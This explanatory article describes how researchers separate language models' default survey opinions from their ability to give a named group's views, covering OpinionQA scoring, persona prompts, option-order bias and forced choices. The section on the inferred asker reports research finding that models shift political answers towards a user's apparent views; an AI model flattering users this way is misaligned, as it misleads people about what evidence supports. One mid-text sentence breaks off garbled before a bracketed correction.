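# Telling a language model's default opinions apart from its ability to represent a group's views when asked

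## Two questions: what a model says by default and what it can say for a group

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one small piece (a token) at a time. When people ask these programs questions that have no correct answer, such as whether the death penalty should exist, the answers are closer to some people's views than to others'. Since the early 2020s, researchers have measured how close the answers are, mostly using the questions and results of public opinion polls.

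Studies of language models' opinions have measured two things. The first is a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt (the text a user gives it) names no group, person or viewpoint. The second is the answers it gives when the prompt asks for the views of a particular group, such as Republicans or people over 65. Results about the two are easy to confuse because the survey questions, and often the scoring, are the same.

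### Where a model's answers come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to an enormous amount of material, much of it from the internet, and the model gradually picks up the patterns in it. This produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training so that it behaves as they want. One post-training technique, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that fit human preferences and penalises those that do not.

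The policy brief *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists people who influence a model at different stages: internet users, whose writing supplies the training data; crowd workers, who give feedback on data and models; and developers, who decide what to collect and how to train. None of these groups is a representative sample of any public, so there is no particular reason to expect a model's default answers to match those of a country or any group within it. Whether they match has to be measured.

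### Putting a poll to a model

Research on language models borrows from pollsters, who have long experience writing clear questions with fixed sets of answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with OpinionQA, a dataset drawn from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel. The Pew Research Center recruits this standing panel of about 10,000 people in the United States from a random sample of postal addresses. OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew asked the panel between 2017 and 2021, covering guns, privacy, race, family life, trust in science and many other topics. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll.

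The researchers edited the questions as little as possible. They gave models each question on its own, so they rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. When Pew asked one question about a list of items (how much does each of these affect your happiness?), they wrote a separate question for each item.

Pew also records traits of its respondents, and Santurkar and colleagues used twelve of them, including age, education, race, religion, party, income and marital status, to form 60 groups. For each group and question, they computed a group distribution, the share of the group's respondents who chose each answer. No poll reaches every kind of person in the right proportion, so they used Pew's survey weights, which count a respondent from an under-sampled part of the population as somewhat more than one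 person. A group distribution is therefore an estimate, and it becomes less reliable as the group gets narrower. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works in this area, warn that an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender.

The model receives a prompt containing the question and its options, each with a letter. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters. If the letters A, B, C and D receive 35, 10, 5 and 0 percent, the other 50 percent goes to tokens that are not answers. Dividing each figure by the letters' total of 50 percent gives 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent, which is the model's answer distribution for the question. This step makes sense only if the letters receive a fair share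 of the probability. Santurkar and colleagues found that they received at least 30 percent on average, though the share varied a good deal between models.

Most Pew questions let people decline to answer, and a refusal has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so the researchers left refusals out of the distribution and compared refusal rates separately. They kept the options in Pew's order, then repeated the analysis with the order changed and with other prompt templates. The companies' software returned only the most probable tokens (100 at OpenAI, 10 at AI21 Labs), so when an answer letter was missing from that list, the researchers assigned it the highest probability it could have had.

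A readout is a way to obtain an answer distribution from a model. A researcher can use the model's token probabilities, draw many answers to the same question and count them, or have the model state the percentages in text.

A model's distribution has the same form as a group's but describes something different. In a group, 40 percent for the first option means that 40 of every 100 people reported that view, whereas in a model it means that a single program would produce that option's letter in about 40 of 100 draws. Santurkar and colleagues refer to models' "opinions" only for brevity and do not consider models to have any.

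The nine models they tested came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are long out of date, but later papers still use the method. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 100 of the OpinionQA questions to five newer models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and compared the answers with people's in much the same way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies the dataset to reward models, which grade a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning from human feedback. It keeps the division between default answers and answers to a prompt that names a group.

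### The alignment score

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) advises against judging how close two answer distributions are by comparing their averages, although that is the simplest comparison. Two groups with quite different views can have the same average. For example, a group that splits evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale has the same average as one that splits evenly between the two middle options.

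OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance. Think of each distribution as sand in a row of buckets, one bucket per answer option. The distance is the least work that turns one arrangement into the other, where shifting all of the sand by one bucket costs 1. With N options the greatest possible distance is N − 1, for sand that must travel from one end of the row to the other. Dividing by N − 1 puts every question on the same footing, whatever its number of options, and subtracting the result from one makes high numbers mean a close match:

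**alignment(D₁, D₂) = average over all questions of [ 1 − W(D₁, D₂) / (N − 1) ]**

D₁ and D₂ are the two answer distributions for a question, W is the Wasserstein distance between them, and N is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible match. Default divergence is the distance between a model's default answers and a given group's answers, so a low alignment score for the default answers means a large default divergence.

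The choice of distance measure matters because survey options usually have an order. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everybody answers with "A great deal". One model puts all its probability on "A fair amount", the next option down, and another puts all of it on "Not at all", the last option. Common measures that ignore order, such as total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares), count both models as completely wrong. The Wasserstein distance on this four-option scale is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, which gives alignment scores of 0.67 and 0.

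This sensitivity to order relies on two conventions, both reasonable. To compute a distance, the researchers number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, which treats the step from "A great deal" to "A fair amount" as equal to the step from "A fair amount" to the next option. When a hedge such as "Neither" comes last in the list, they assign it the mean of the other numbers.

An invented question with four ordered options shows how the score works. Group A leans towards the first option and group B towards the last. The model's default answers lean further towards the first option than either group's.

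| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model's default | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

When answer options are ordered, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. After the first three options, Group A's running totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent, and the model's are 70, 90 and 100 percent. The gaps are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.6 and the alignment score is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.80. Group B's running totals are 10, 30 and 60 percent. Its gaps from the model are 60, 60 and 40 points, so the distance is 1.6 and the score is 1 − 1.6/3, or 0.47.

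The default is clearly nearer to group A. I would be wrong to call 0.80 a good match, however, would be the natural worry, and

[Correction: the paragraph above broke off in a garbled sentence. The next paragraph replaces it.]

The default is clearly nearer to group A, but 0.80 is a weaker match than it looks. The model gives no weight to the option that a tenth of group A chose, and it gives the first option nearly double group A's share. A program that picked letters at random, 25 percent for each, would score 0.83 with both groups. The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. A model that answered 20/30/20/30 would also score 0.80 with group A, although it errs towards group B.

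No change to the default could make it match both groups. Their distributions are 1.0 apart, so any default's distances to A and B must add up to at least 1.0. The two alignment scores can therefore add up to at most 1.67, and a default that matched group A perfectly would score 0.67 with group B. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about Democrats and Republicans on guns.

Matching the population as a whole does not solve this problem. If groups A and B are equally large, the population's distribution is 25 percent for each option, and the program that picks letters at random matches it perfectly. Wu and Bodhwani construct a starker case with two equally large groups and two options. In one group, 80 percent of people prefer the first option, and in the other, 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures matches the population perfectly but is badly wrong about both groups.

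The scores of 0.80 and 0.47 describe the model when the prompt mentions neither group. They don't show how it would answer if told to respond as a member of group B. It might move its weight down the scale and end up near 10/20/30/40, keep answering 70/20/10/0, or overshoot and put nearly everything on the last option.

### Asking for a group's view

The usual way to test whether a model can represent a group's views is persona prompting, in which the model is told to answer as a member of a stated group or as a described person. Santurkar and colleagues used three forms of it. In the first, the prompt includes an earlier survey question, such as one about party affiliation, with the group's answer filled in. The second gives the same information as a short biographical statement in free text, and the third instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

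Lutz and colleagues reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found that they differ mainly in how they assign the role and how they indicate the group. A prompt can assign the role by addressing the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describing somebody in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or staging an interview in which the respondent has already given her gender and ethnicity. It can indicate the group with an ordinary description, a labelled category like those in survey data, or only a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

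Steerability is how well a model gives a specified group's views when a prompt asks for them. To measure it, Santurkar and colleagues chose 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. For each question they computed the alignment score under each of the three prompts, kept the highest, and averaged the results. This method favors a high score, since someone who didn't already know the group's answers couldn't tell which prompt to keep. A low score shows that these three prompts failed, but a different prompt might work.

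Fine-tuning can also steer a model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares a small model, phi-3, in its default state and under persona prompts, with fine-tuned variants called OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT's makers trained each variant on text from one demographic group, taken from internet forums such as one where Germans answer questions.

The limit on default answers does not apply to a steerable model, because each group gets its own prompt. In the invented example, a model could score 1 with group A under one prompt and 1 with group B under the next, regardless of how it answers when the prompt names no group.

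### Why one property does not settle the other

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, illustrate the difference with a recipe. An assistant may well suggest a dish with animal products to a user it knows nothing about, but it should suggest a vegan dish once it learns that the user is vegan. Its default recipes alone don't show whether it can do this, because it may simply have had no reason to suggest a vegan dish.

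Dierking and colleagues use the term default collapse to describe a model whose responses concentrate on one perspective in ordinary use and rarely express alternatives. They distinguish this from loss of steerability, where instructions to take another perspective become less effective, and state that neither implies the other. A model can favor one perspective by default and remain fully steerable. Conversely, the random letter-picker spreads its default answers as evenly as possible, but naming a group has no effect on how it answers. The two problems can still occur together, as they did when the researchers trained models towards one side of a disagreement.

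Sorensen and colleagues define a steerable model as one whose response faithfully reflects the perspective in the prompt, so a change in the answers is not enough to show steerability. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can react strongly to a group's name while drawing on stereotypes. What counts as faithful also depends on the request. An ethical theory may permit only one answer to a dilemma, but a group of people seldom agrees on one, so a faithful answer for group B has to represent the 10 percent who chose the first option as well as the 40 percent who chose the last.

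A high score is not necessarily desirable. Santurkar and colleagues intend their measures for examining a model's behaviour and advise against optimising for them indiscriminately, because a close match with a group can include its prejudices, and a model that readily adopts any group's views could help create echo chambers. Sorensen and colleagues argue, on the other hand, that if developers tie a model so firmly to one outlook that it cannot adopt another, it is of little use to people who do not share that outlook.

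## Measuring the default answers

No fixed alignment score separates agreement from divergence, so anyone who claims that a model's defaults diverge from a group's views needs a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues used human baselines. They scored each of their 60 groups against the US population as a whole, and scored pairs of groups against each other on contentious topics.

### What OpinionQA found in 2023

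Each of the 60 groups matched the population better than any of the nine models did. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

The models also differed in which groups they matched best. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. AI21 Labs' one feedback-tuned model behaved like the base models, so feedback training did not always bring the shift. The alignment scores of two OpenAI models, the base model ada and the feedback-tuned text-davinci-003, give an idea of its size:

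| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

Within each column, the gaps between groups are modest, and they run in opposite directions for the two models. Compared with ada, text-davinci-003 is a worse match for every group, including liberals. A model can be "closest to liberals" and still match every group poorly, because "closest" only ranks the groups.

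The feedback-tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored badly partly because it put over 99 percent of its probability on one option for most questions, whereas the members of any real group disagree. To find out which groups favoured that option, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's distribution until its most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, the model's answers then aligned with those of liberals and moderates. The model gave the typical liberal answer but did not reproduce the range of opinion among liberals, which is an early case of default collapse.

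The lean varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI's description of the crowd workers who rated outputs for InstructGPT, an earlier feedback-tuned model, lists almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but do not claim to have shown it, since OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

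### Measurements of newer models

Newer models still lean left by default. Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,540 questions from the same Pew panel. When the prompt included nothing about the asker, each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, this rose to 75 to 82 percent. The human answers date from 2017 to 2021, so the study compares recent models with somewhat older opinions.

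These shares count the questions on which a model is closer to one group than another, without measuring how close it is. Each model answered each question once in the main run, so its "distribution" was a single option. If the model in the earlier invented example had answered with the first option, it would have scored 0.67 with group A and 0.33 with group B, and would have counted as closer to A on that question. The program that picks letters at random scores higher with A, at 0.83.

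Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. This online questionnaire has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and scores respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The larger models leaned left and libertarian. The lean was clearest in the largest Gemma model, whose most probable answer pointed left on 71 percent of the economic statements, and in the largest Qwen model, at 67 percent. The smallest Gemma model scored 50 percent, which is what a model would score if it ignored what the statements said.

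The compass test has no data on how a group's answers are distributed, so it can show that a model leans in some direction but not that its default answers differ from the group's. Debevc and colleagues add that the test has hardly changed since 2001 and that its zero point may not match the average view of any particular public.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) evaluates the company's models using its own definition and measure of bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in previous models. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. They did so mostly by voicing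 personal opinions, covering the sides unequally or escalating with charged language.

Anthropic has reported a political bias assessment for each of its models since February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and a language model compares and grades the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts as a check on Claude's grades, and that the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

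Neither company's test compares the model's answers with those of a group of people. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still choose Democrats' answers in a poll, so the 30 percent fall in OpenAI's measure doesn't show how far GPT-5's default answers are from any group's. Both companies also evaluated their own models.

### Option order and labels

The probabilities a model gives to the answer letters can be read as its answer distribution only if they depend on what the options say. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this with 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The questions concern facts such as sex, health insurance and income. People's answers split evenly on some questions and hardly at all on others. For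 example, about half of respondents are women, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers to these two questions were about equally spread out.

The letters themselves were part of the reason. The researchers put the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, for long lists) while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They then computed each model's preference for the letter A:

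**A-bias = P("A") − 1/k**

P("A") is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders, and k is the number of options. If only the content of the answers mattered, A-bias would be zero, because each answer is labeled A equally often. All the models showed a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost regardless of the question. Instruction tuning did not weaken the bias. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex turned an apparent surplus of one sex into a surplus of the other.

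Averaging over the orders removes this bias. The base models' answers were then close to an even split on every question. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state, than to a perfectly even split. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Instruction tuning tended to bring the answers nearer to the census only among models with more than 70 billion parameters.

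This gives a more mundane explanation for part of the 2023 results. Santurkar and colleagues thought the base models might match the same groups because they had all learned from similar pools of internet writers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, on the census questions and on other surveys from earlier studies, that models appear to best represent whichever group's answers are closest to uniform. A model could therefore match a group without having learned anything about its opinions. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they reordered the options, but this doesn't rule out the mundane explanation, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will rank the groups the same way whatever the order.

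### Forced choices and free answers

A multiple-choice format also makes a model choose when it otherwise might not. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. When the researchers gave ten models the test's statements and four options without insisting on a choice, four of the models never chose an option. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for 75.8 percent of the statements.

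They then read 100 of the responses that contained no valid choice. In 95 percent, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 percent it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 percent were outright refusals. Forcing the model to choose replaces these responses with one of four labels, although a user who asked the same question would have received the two-sided discussion.

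Röttger and colleagues tried four prompts meant to force a choice, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to threats that the user would lose a job. One Mistral model always complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the prompts that mentioned bad consequences. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters also forces a choice, though less visibly, because the researcher discards whatever probability goes to other text.

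Small changes of wording also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten versions of the opening question that all had the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" a statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. Those two positions are further apart than the ones the test's own website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

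*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices on the grounds that the millions of responses it compares would be too expensive to collect as free text. It also cites work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different political tests. This is a fair defence of claims about which way a model leans, and the direction also held under Röttger and colleagues' rewordings. But the defence doesn't justify quoting a model's exact position or ranking two models with similar positions. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the format their users will use and limiting the conclusions to that format.

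Letting models answer in free text does not necessarily weaken their political lean. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer in English first and then choose the option that matched it. Without an explicit reasoning mode, their answers were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than under direct multiple choice, on scales from −10 to 10, though the uncertainty ranges included zero. With Qwen's reasoning mode switched on, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt set-ups per model were the same in both formats, so these differences are rough estimates.

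### The model's guess about who is asking

A default prompt doesn't name a person or group, but a multiple-choice question about politics still hints at the kind of person who might send it. Language models tend to adapt their answers to a user's apparent views, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that some of the measured political lean was sycophancy towards an imagined researcher.

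The researchers took the 500 Pew questions with the largest gaps between the parties, along with the compass test and a shorter Pew quiz, and changed only the line before each question. One condition had no such line. In the other five, the line introduced the asker as a conservative Republican ("As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following ..."), a progressive Democrat, an academic who audits AI systems, a researcher at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. None of these is persona prompting, because each line describes the user without instructing the model to answer as somebody else.

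Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions. The progressive cue raised this share to between 85 and 93 percent, and the conservative cue lowered it to between 14 and 43 percent. Measured as a change in normalised Wasserstein distance, the conservative cue had an average effect of 0.081, about eight times the progressive cue's 0.010. The academic auditor introduction made almost no difference.

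Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to what the default prompt already implies about the person asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, they had the models first name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent under the progressive cue and 19 percent under the conservative one. When another prompt asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of 353 responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies only as evidence of how the models respond to the prompt, because a model's account of its own workings can be wrong.

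A further probe bears more directly on the default result. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a survey that came in the mail. On the same 30 questions, they measured how far the answers moved away from those of Democrats:

| Asker | Change in distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Student | −0.008 |
| Retiree | +0.032 |
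| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Progressive Democrat | −0.07 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.47 |

Replacing the academic with a retiree moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative cue did. If most of the lean came from a guess that the user was a left-leaning academic, this change should have removed a good part of it. The default lean therefore seems to hold for a range of users who don't mention their politics, but it does not reliably predict the answers a declared conservative will get. Törnberg and Schimmel regard the lean as real under default prompts and do not argue that a neutral prompt would remove it.

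It is less clear that the conservative cue works through sycophancy. A model could also treat the cue as an instruction to give conservative answers, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the effect. They argue that it doesn't account for all of it, partly because models that started further left moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. But that correlation is based on six models, and it could appear under either explanation. If the cue moves every model to similar conservative answers, the models that start further left have to move further.

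### Groups whose answers are nearly uniform

Even a carefully measured default can produce a misleading ranking of groups. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared models' answers with those of the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The prompt named no country and asked what percentage of people would choose each option. A model's response to that question can differ from the answer it would give itself. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched the United States best and Mongolia second best, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text.

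Mongolians' answers to the survey are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages that OLMo states. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well completely uniform answers would match each country:

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
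| Uniform answers | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

OLMo scores almost the same for Mongolia and the United States, but uniform answers score higher for Mongolia. Uniform answers fall 0.137 short of a perfect score for Mongolia, and OLMo closes 0.025 of that gap, or 18 percent. For the United States, it closes 0.092 of a 0.200 gap, or 46 percent. Llama and Qwen both score about 0.1 lower for Myanmar than for Mongolia, but they improve on uniform answers by more for Myanmar.

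Mongolia's second place in OLMo's ranking was also an extreme result, since it ranked between 8th and 26th for the other five models that Liu and colleagues tested. When they mixed the stated percentages with the models' token probabilities, which are much more concentrated, Mongolia fell in all six rankings, dropping to 10th in OLMo's. OLMo's answers may still be close to Mongolian opinion, but a score of 0.888 isn't evidence of that when uniform answers score 0.863.

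### Checks to run on a measured default

The order of the options is the easiest thing to check. Four options have 24 possible orders, but most of them scramble a scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Debevc and colleagues keep the scale intact by averaging over four versions of each question: the original, one with the answer texts reversed, one with the letters reversed, and one with both reversed. Without this step, a model that always picked the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre of the compass on the social axis. With averaging, a model that always chose the same letter or position would score at the centre. A score near the centre may therefore come from a model that ignores the statements, as the smallest Gemma model's answers show.

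Testing the effect of wording takes more versions of a prompt than testing the effect of order. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features for each model at each level of numerical precision, and found that language alone often moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points. It is better to report the spread along with the average. Setting a model to return its single most probable answer makes its answer to any one prompt repeatable, but it also makes small changes to the prompt matter more. A few versions should also include an introduction by an ordinary, non-partisan asker.

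For the free-text check, a researcher lets the model answer in its own words and then classifies the answer, with categories for arguing both sides and for taking no position. The classification also needs checking. Debevc and colleagues had each model classify its own written answers. In clear cases, the classifications matched the stance stated in the text 95 percent of the time overall, but only 75 percent of the time for the smallest Gemma model. If a model's free-text and multiple-choice answers favor different positions, its default depends on the format, and a single figure would hide that.

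The uniform baseline is easy to compute because it requires only the group distributions. Studies should report it alongside every group's score, particularly when they rank groups.

The human floor measures how much of a shortfall could come from the survey's sampling error. To estimate it, a researcher can split a group's respondents at random into two halves and score one against the other. OpinionQA's comparisons between different groups do not provide this floor, because those groups really disagree. For simple random samples, a researcher can also estimate the floor in advance. If F is one of a group's running totals and each half contains n people, the gap between the halves' running totals has a standard deviation of √(2F(1 − F)/n) and an average size of about 0.8 times that. In the invented example, group A has running totals of 40, 70 and 90 percent, so two halves of 100 people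 would score about 0.95 against each other, and two halves of 1,000 about 0.985. Survey weights usually make the error somewhat larger. Sampling error of this size cannot explain text-davinci-003's score of 0.72 with liberals, but a model that scored 0.95 with a narrow group of 200 respondents might have no measurable divergence from that group.

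## Asking the model to answer as a member of a group

Persona prompting is the easiest way to test a model's steerability, since it changes only the text before the question. Published results conflict, partly because researchers differ in what they compare the steered answers with.

### Ways to name the group

The three types of prompt in OpinionQA can differ by only a few words. *Reward Model Perspectives* reuses them and gives the versions for a female persona. The survey-answer version puts a question about sex at birth, already answered "Female", before the real question. The biographical version includes the sentence "I was born as a female", and the pretending version tells the model to answer as if it had been born female.

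Lutz and colleagues found that using the interview format and replacing group labels with names both reduced stereotyping and brought the model's answers closer to those of real people. But names suit only some groups, because a name conveys gender and ethnicity together and can't identify a political moderate or a person without a high-school diploma.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, review the formats used in earlier studies and report that role-play, in which the model speaks as the respondent, produces more differentiated answers than describing the respondent in the third person. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because simulated groups can differ more than real ones do. In their own experiment, they listed the persona's country, sex, age group and education as plain facts in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come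 before a conversation), without role-play or backstories.

They gave 63 such personas from the United States, Poland and China to one open model from each country. No model matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all with Chinese personas, at a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.436 (an alignment score of about 0.56). It was much smaller than the other two models, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

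Researchers can also ask the question in the country's own language, with or without naming the country. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu that covered seven models, 64 countries and eight languages. Matching the language to the country improved the scores, but the gain was small compared with the lead Western countries already had. Language also identifies a group only loosely, since Spanish, for example, is spoken by both Chileans and Spaniards.

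### OpinionQA's steerability score

Written as a formula, the steerability score that Santurkar and colleagues used is:

**steerability(m, G) = average over all questions of [ highest of the three alignment scores between m's steered answers and G's answers ]**

Here m is the model and G the group, and each of the three scores comes from one type of prompt.

On the 500 contentious questions, every model except ada matched the opinions of the 22 groups somewhat better when the prompt named the group. None of the disparities between groups disappeared. In most cases the match improved by about the same factor for every group, so a model still matched some groups worse than others.

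The steered scores of three OpenAI models show what remained:

| Group in the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.773 |
| Moderates | 0.860 | 0.799 | 0.755 |
| Conservatives | 0.845 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Protestants | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| Atheists | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.756 |
| College graduates | 0.853 | 0.814 | 0.742 |
| Less than high school | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.732 |

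These figures are not comparable with the default scores given earlier for ada and text-davinci-003, which cover all of OpinionQA's questions, but the order of the groups is still informative. Of the 22 groups, atheists were davinci's worst match both by default and after steering, and people without a high-school diploma were among its best matches both times. The model text-davinci-002 had the smallest gap between its best and worst groups, at 0.033, compared with 0.070 for davinci.

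The base model davinci also matched liberals better than text-davinci-003 did when both were prompted to answer as liberals, even though text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals by default. This measure favors a model that spreads its probability more evenly across the answers, so davinci may have matched better without having learned more about liberals. If text-davinci-003 still put nearly all its probability on one option under a persona prompt, it would score badly with any group whose members disagree.

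### Why the comparison flatters steering

The default gets one prompt and one attempt, whereas the steered score keeps the best of three for every question. An invented case with three questions shows how much this can matter:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Biography | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pretending | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
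| Best of the three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the default also averages 0.80, the formula gives a gain of 0.10, although no prompt that a user could choose in advance does better than the default. This gain grows as the scores vary more between prompts. If the three scores for a question vary independently and normally around the same mean, the highest will be about 0.85 standard deviations above it on average. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that is a gain of about 0.04 from prompts that may contain no useful information about the group.

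Extra text can also help a model for reasons unrelated to the group. Santurkar and colleagues checked their default results by adding a neutral instruction to read the question carefully and select one option. On the same 500 questions, this raised davinci's match with the general population from 0.793 to 0.844. An instruction that also contained an example of the answer format raised it to 0.852. The survey-answer prompt also includes a completed multiple-choice question, so it may help partly by demonstrating the format.

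Men and women together make up the whole population, so their scores should be close to the population's, which allows a rough comparison. With steering, davinci scored 0.869 for men and 0.864 for women. Most of the increase from 0.793 to these scores is therefore possible without mentioning a group, and choosing the best of three prompts could account for the rest.

The same explanation doesn't work for text-davinci-003. The neutral instruction with the format example lowered its score from 0.699 to 0.684, whereas steering with persona prompts gave 0.734 for men and 0.748 for women. The persona prompts helped this model in a way the neutral instruction did not. But having three attempts can also raise the score most for a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option.

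These biases all favour steering, so the finding that the gains were modest and the disparities remained is more convincing. But the biases also make it harder to say whether the gains were real. A fairer test would choose the prompt on half of the questions and score it on the other half, and would give the default condition a neutral prompt of similar length and format.

### When the gap closes and a group loses

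A disparity can also disappear without the model representing every group better. In the invented example from earlier, group A's real answers are 40/30/20/10 and group B's are 10/20/30/40. Suppose that persona prompts produce these answers:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score by default | Score when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering as group A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
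| Model answering as group B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

For group A, the gaps between the running totals are now 50, 30 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.9 and the score is 0.70. Group B's score is the same because its figures are the mirror image of A's.

The gap of 0.33 between the groups has disappeared, and the average score has risen from 0.63 to 0.70. Reporting only these two improvements would leave out that the model now represents group A less accurately than it did when the prompt didn't mention the group, and that the program that picks letters at random would still score higher for both groups, at 0.83. The steered answers for the two groups also differ much more than the groups' real answers do, which raises the separate question of whether the model is caricaturing them.

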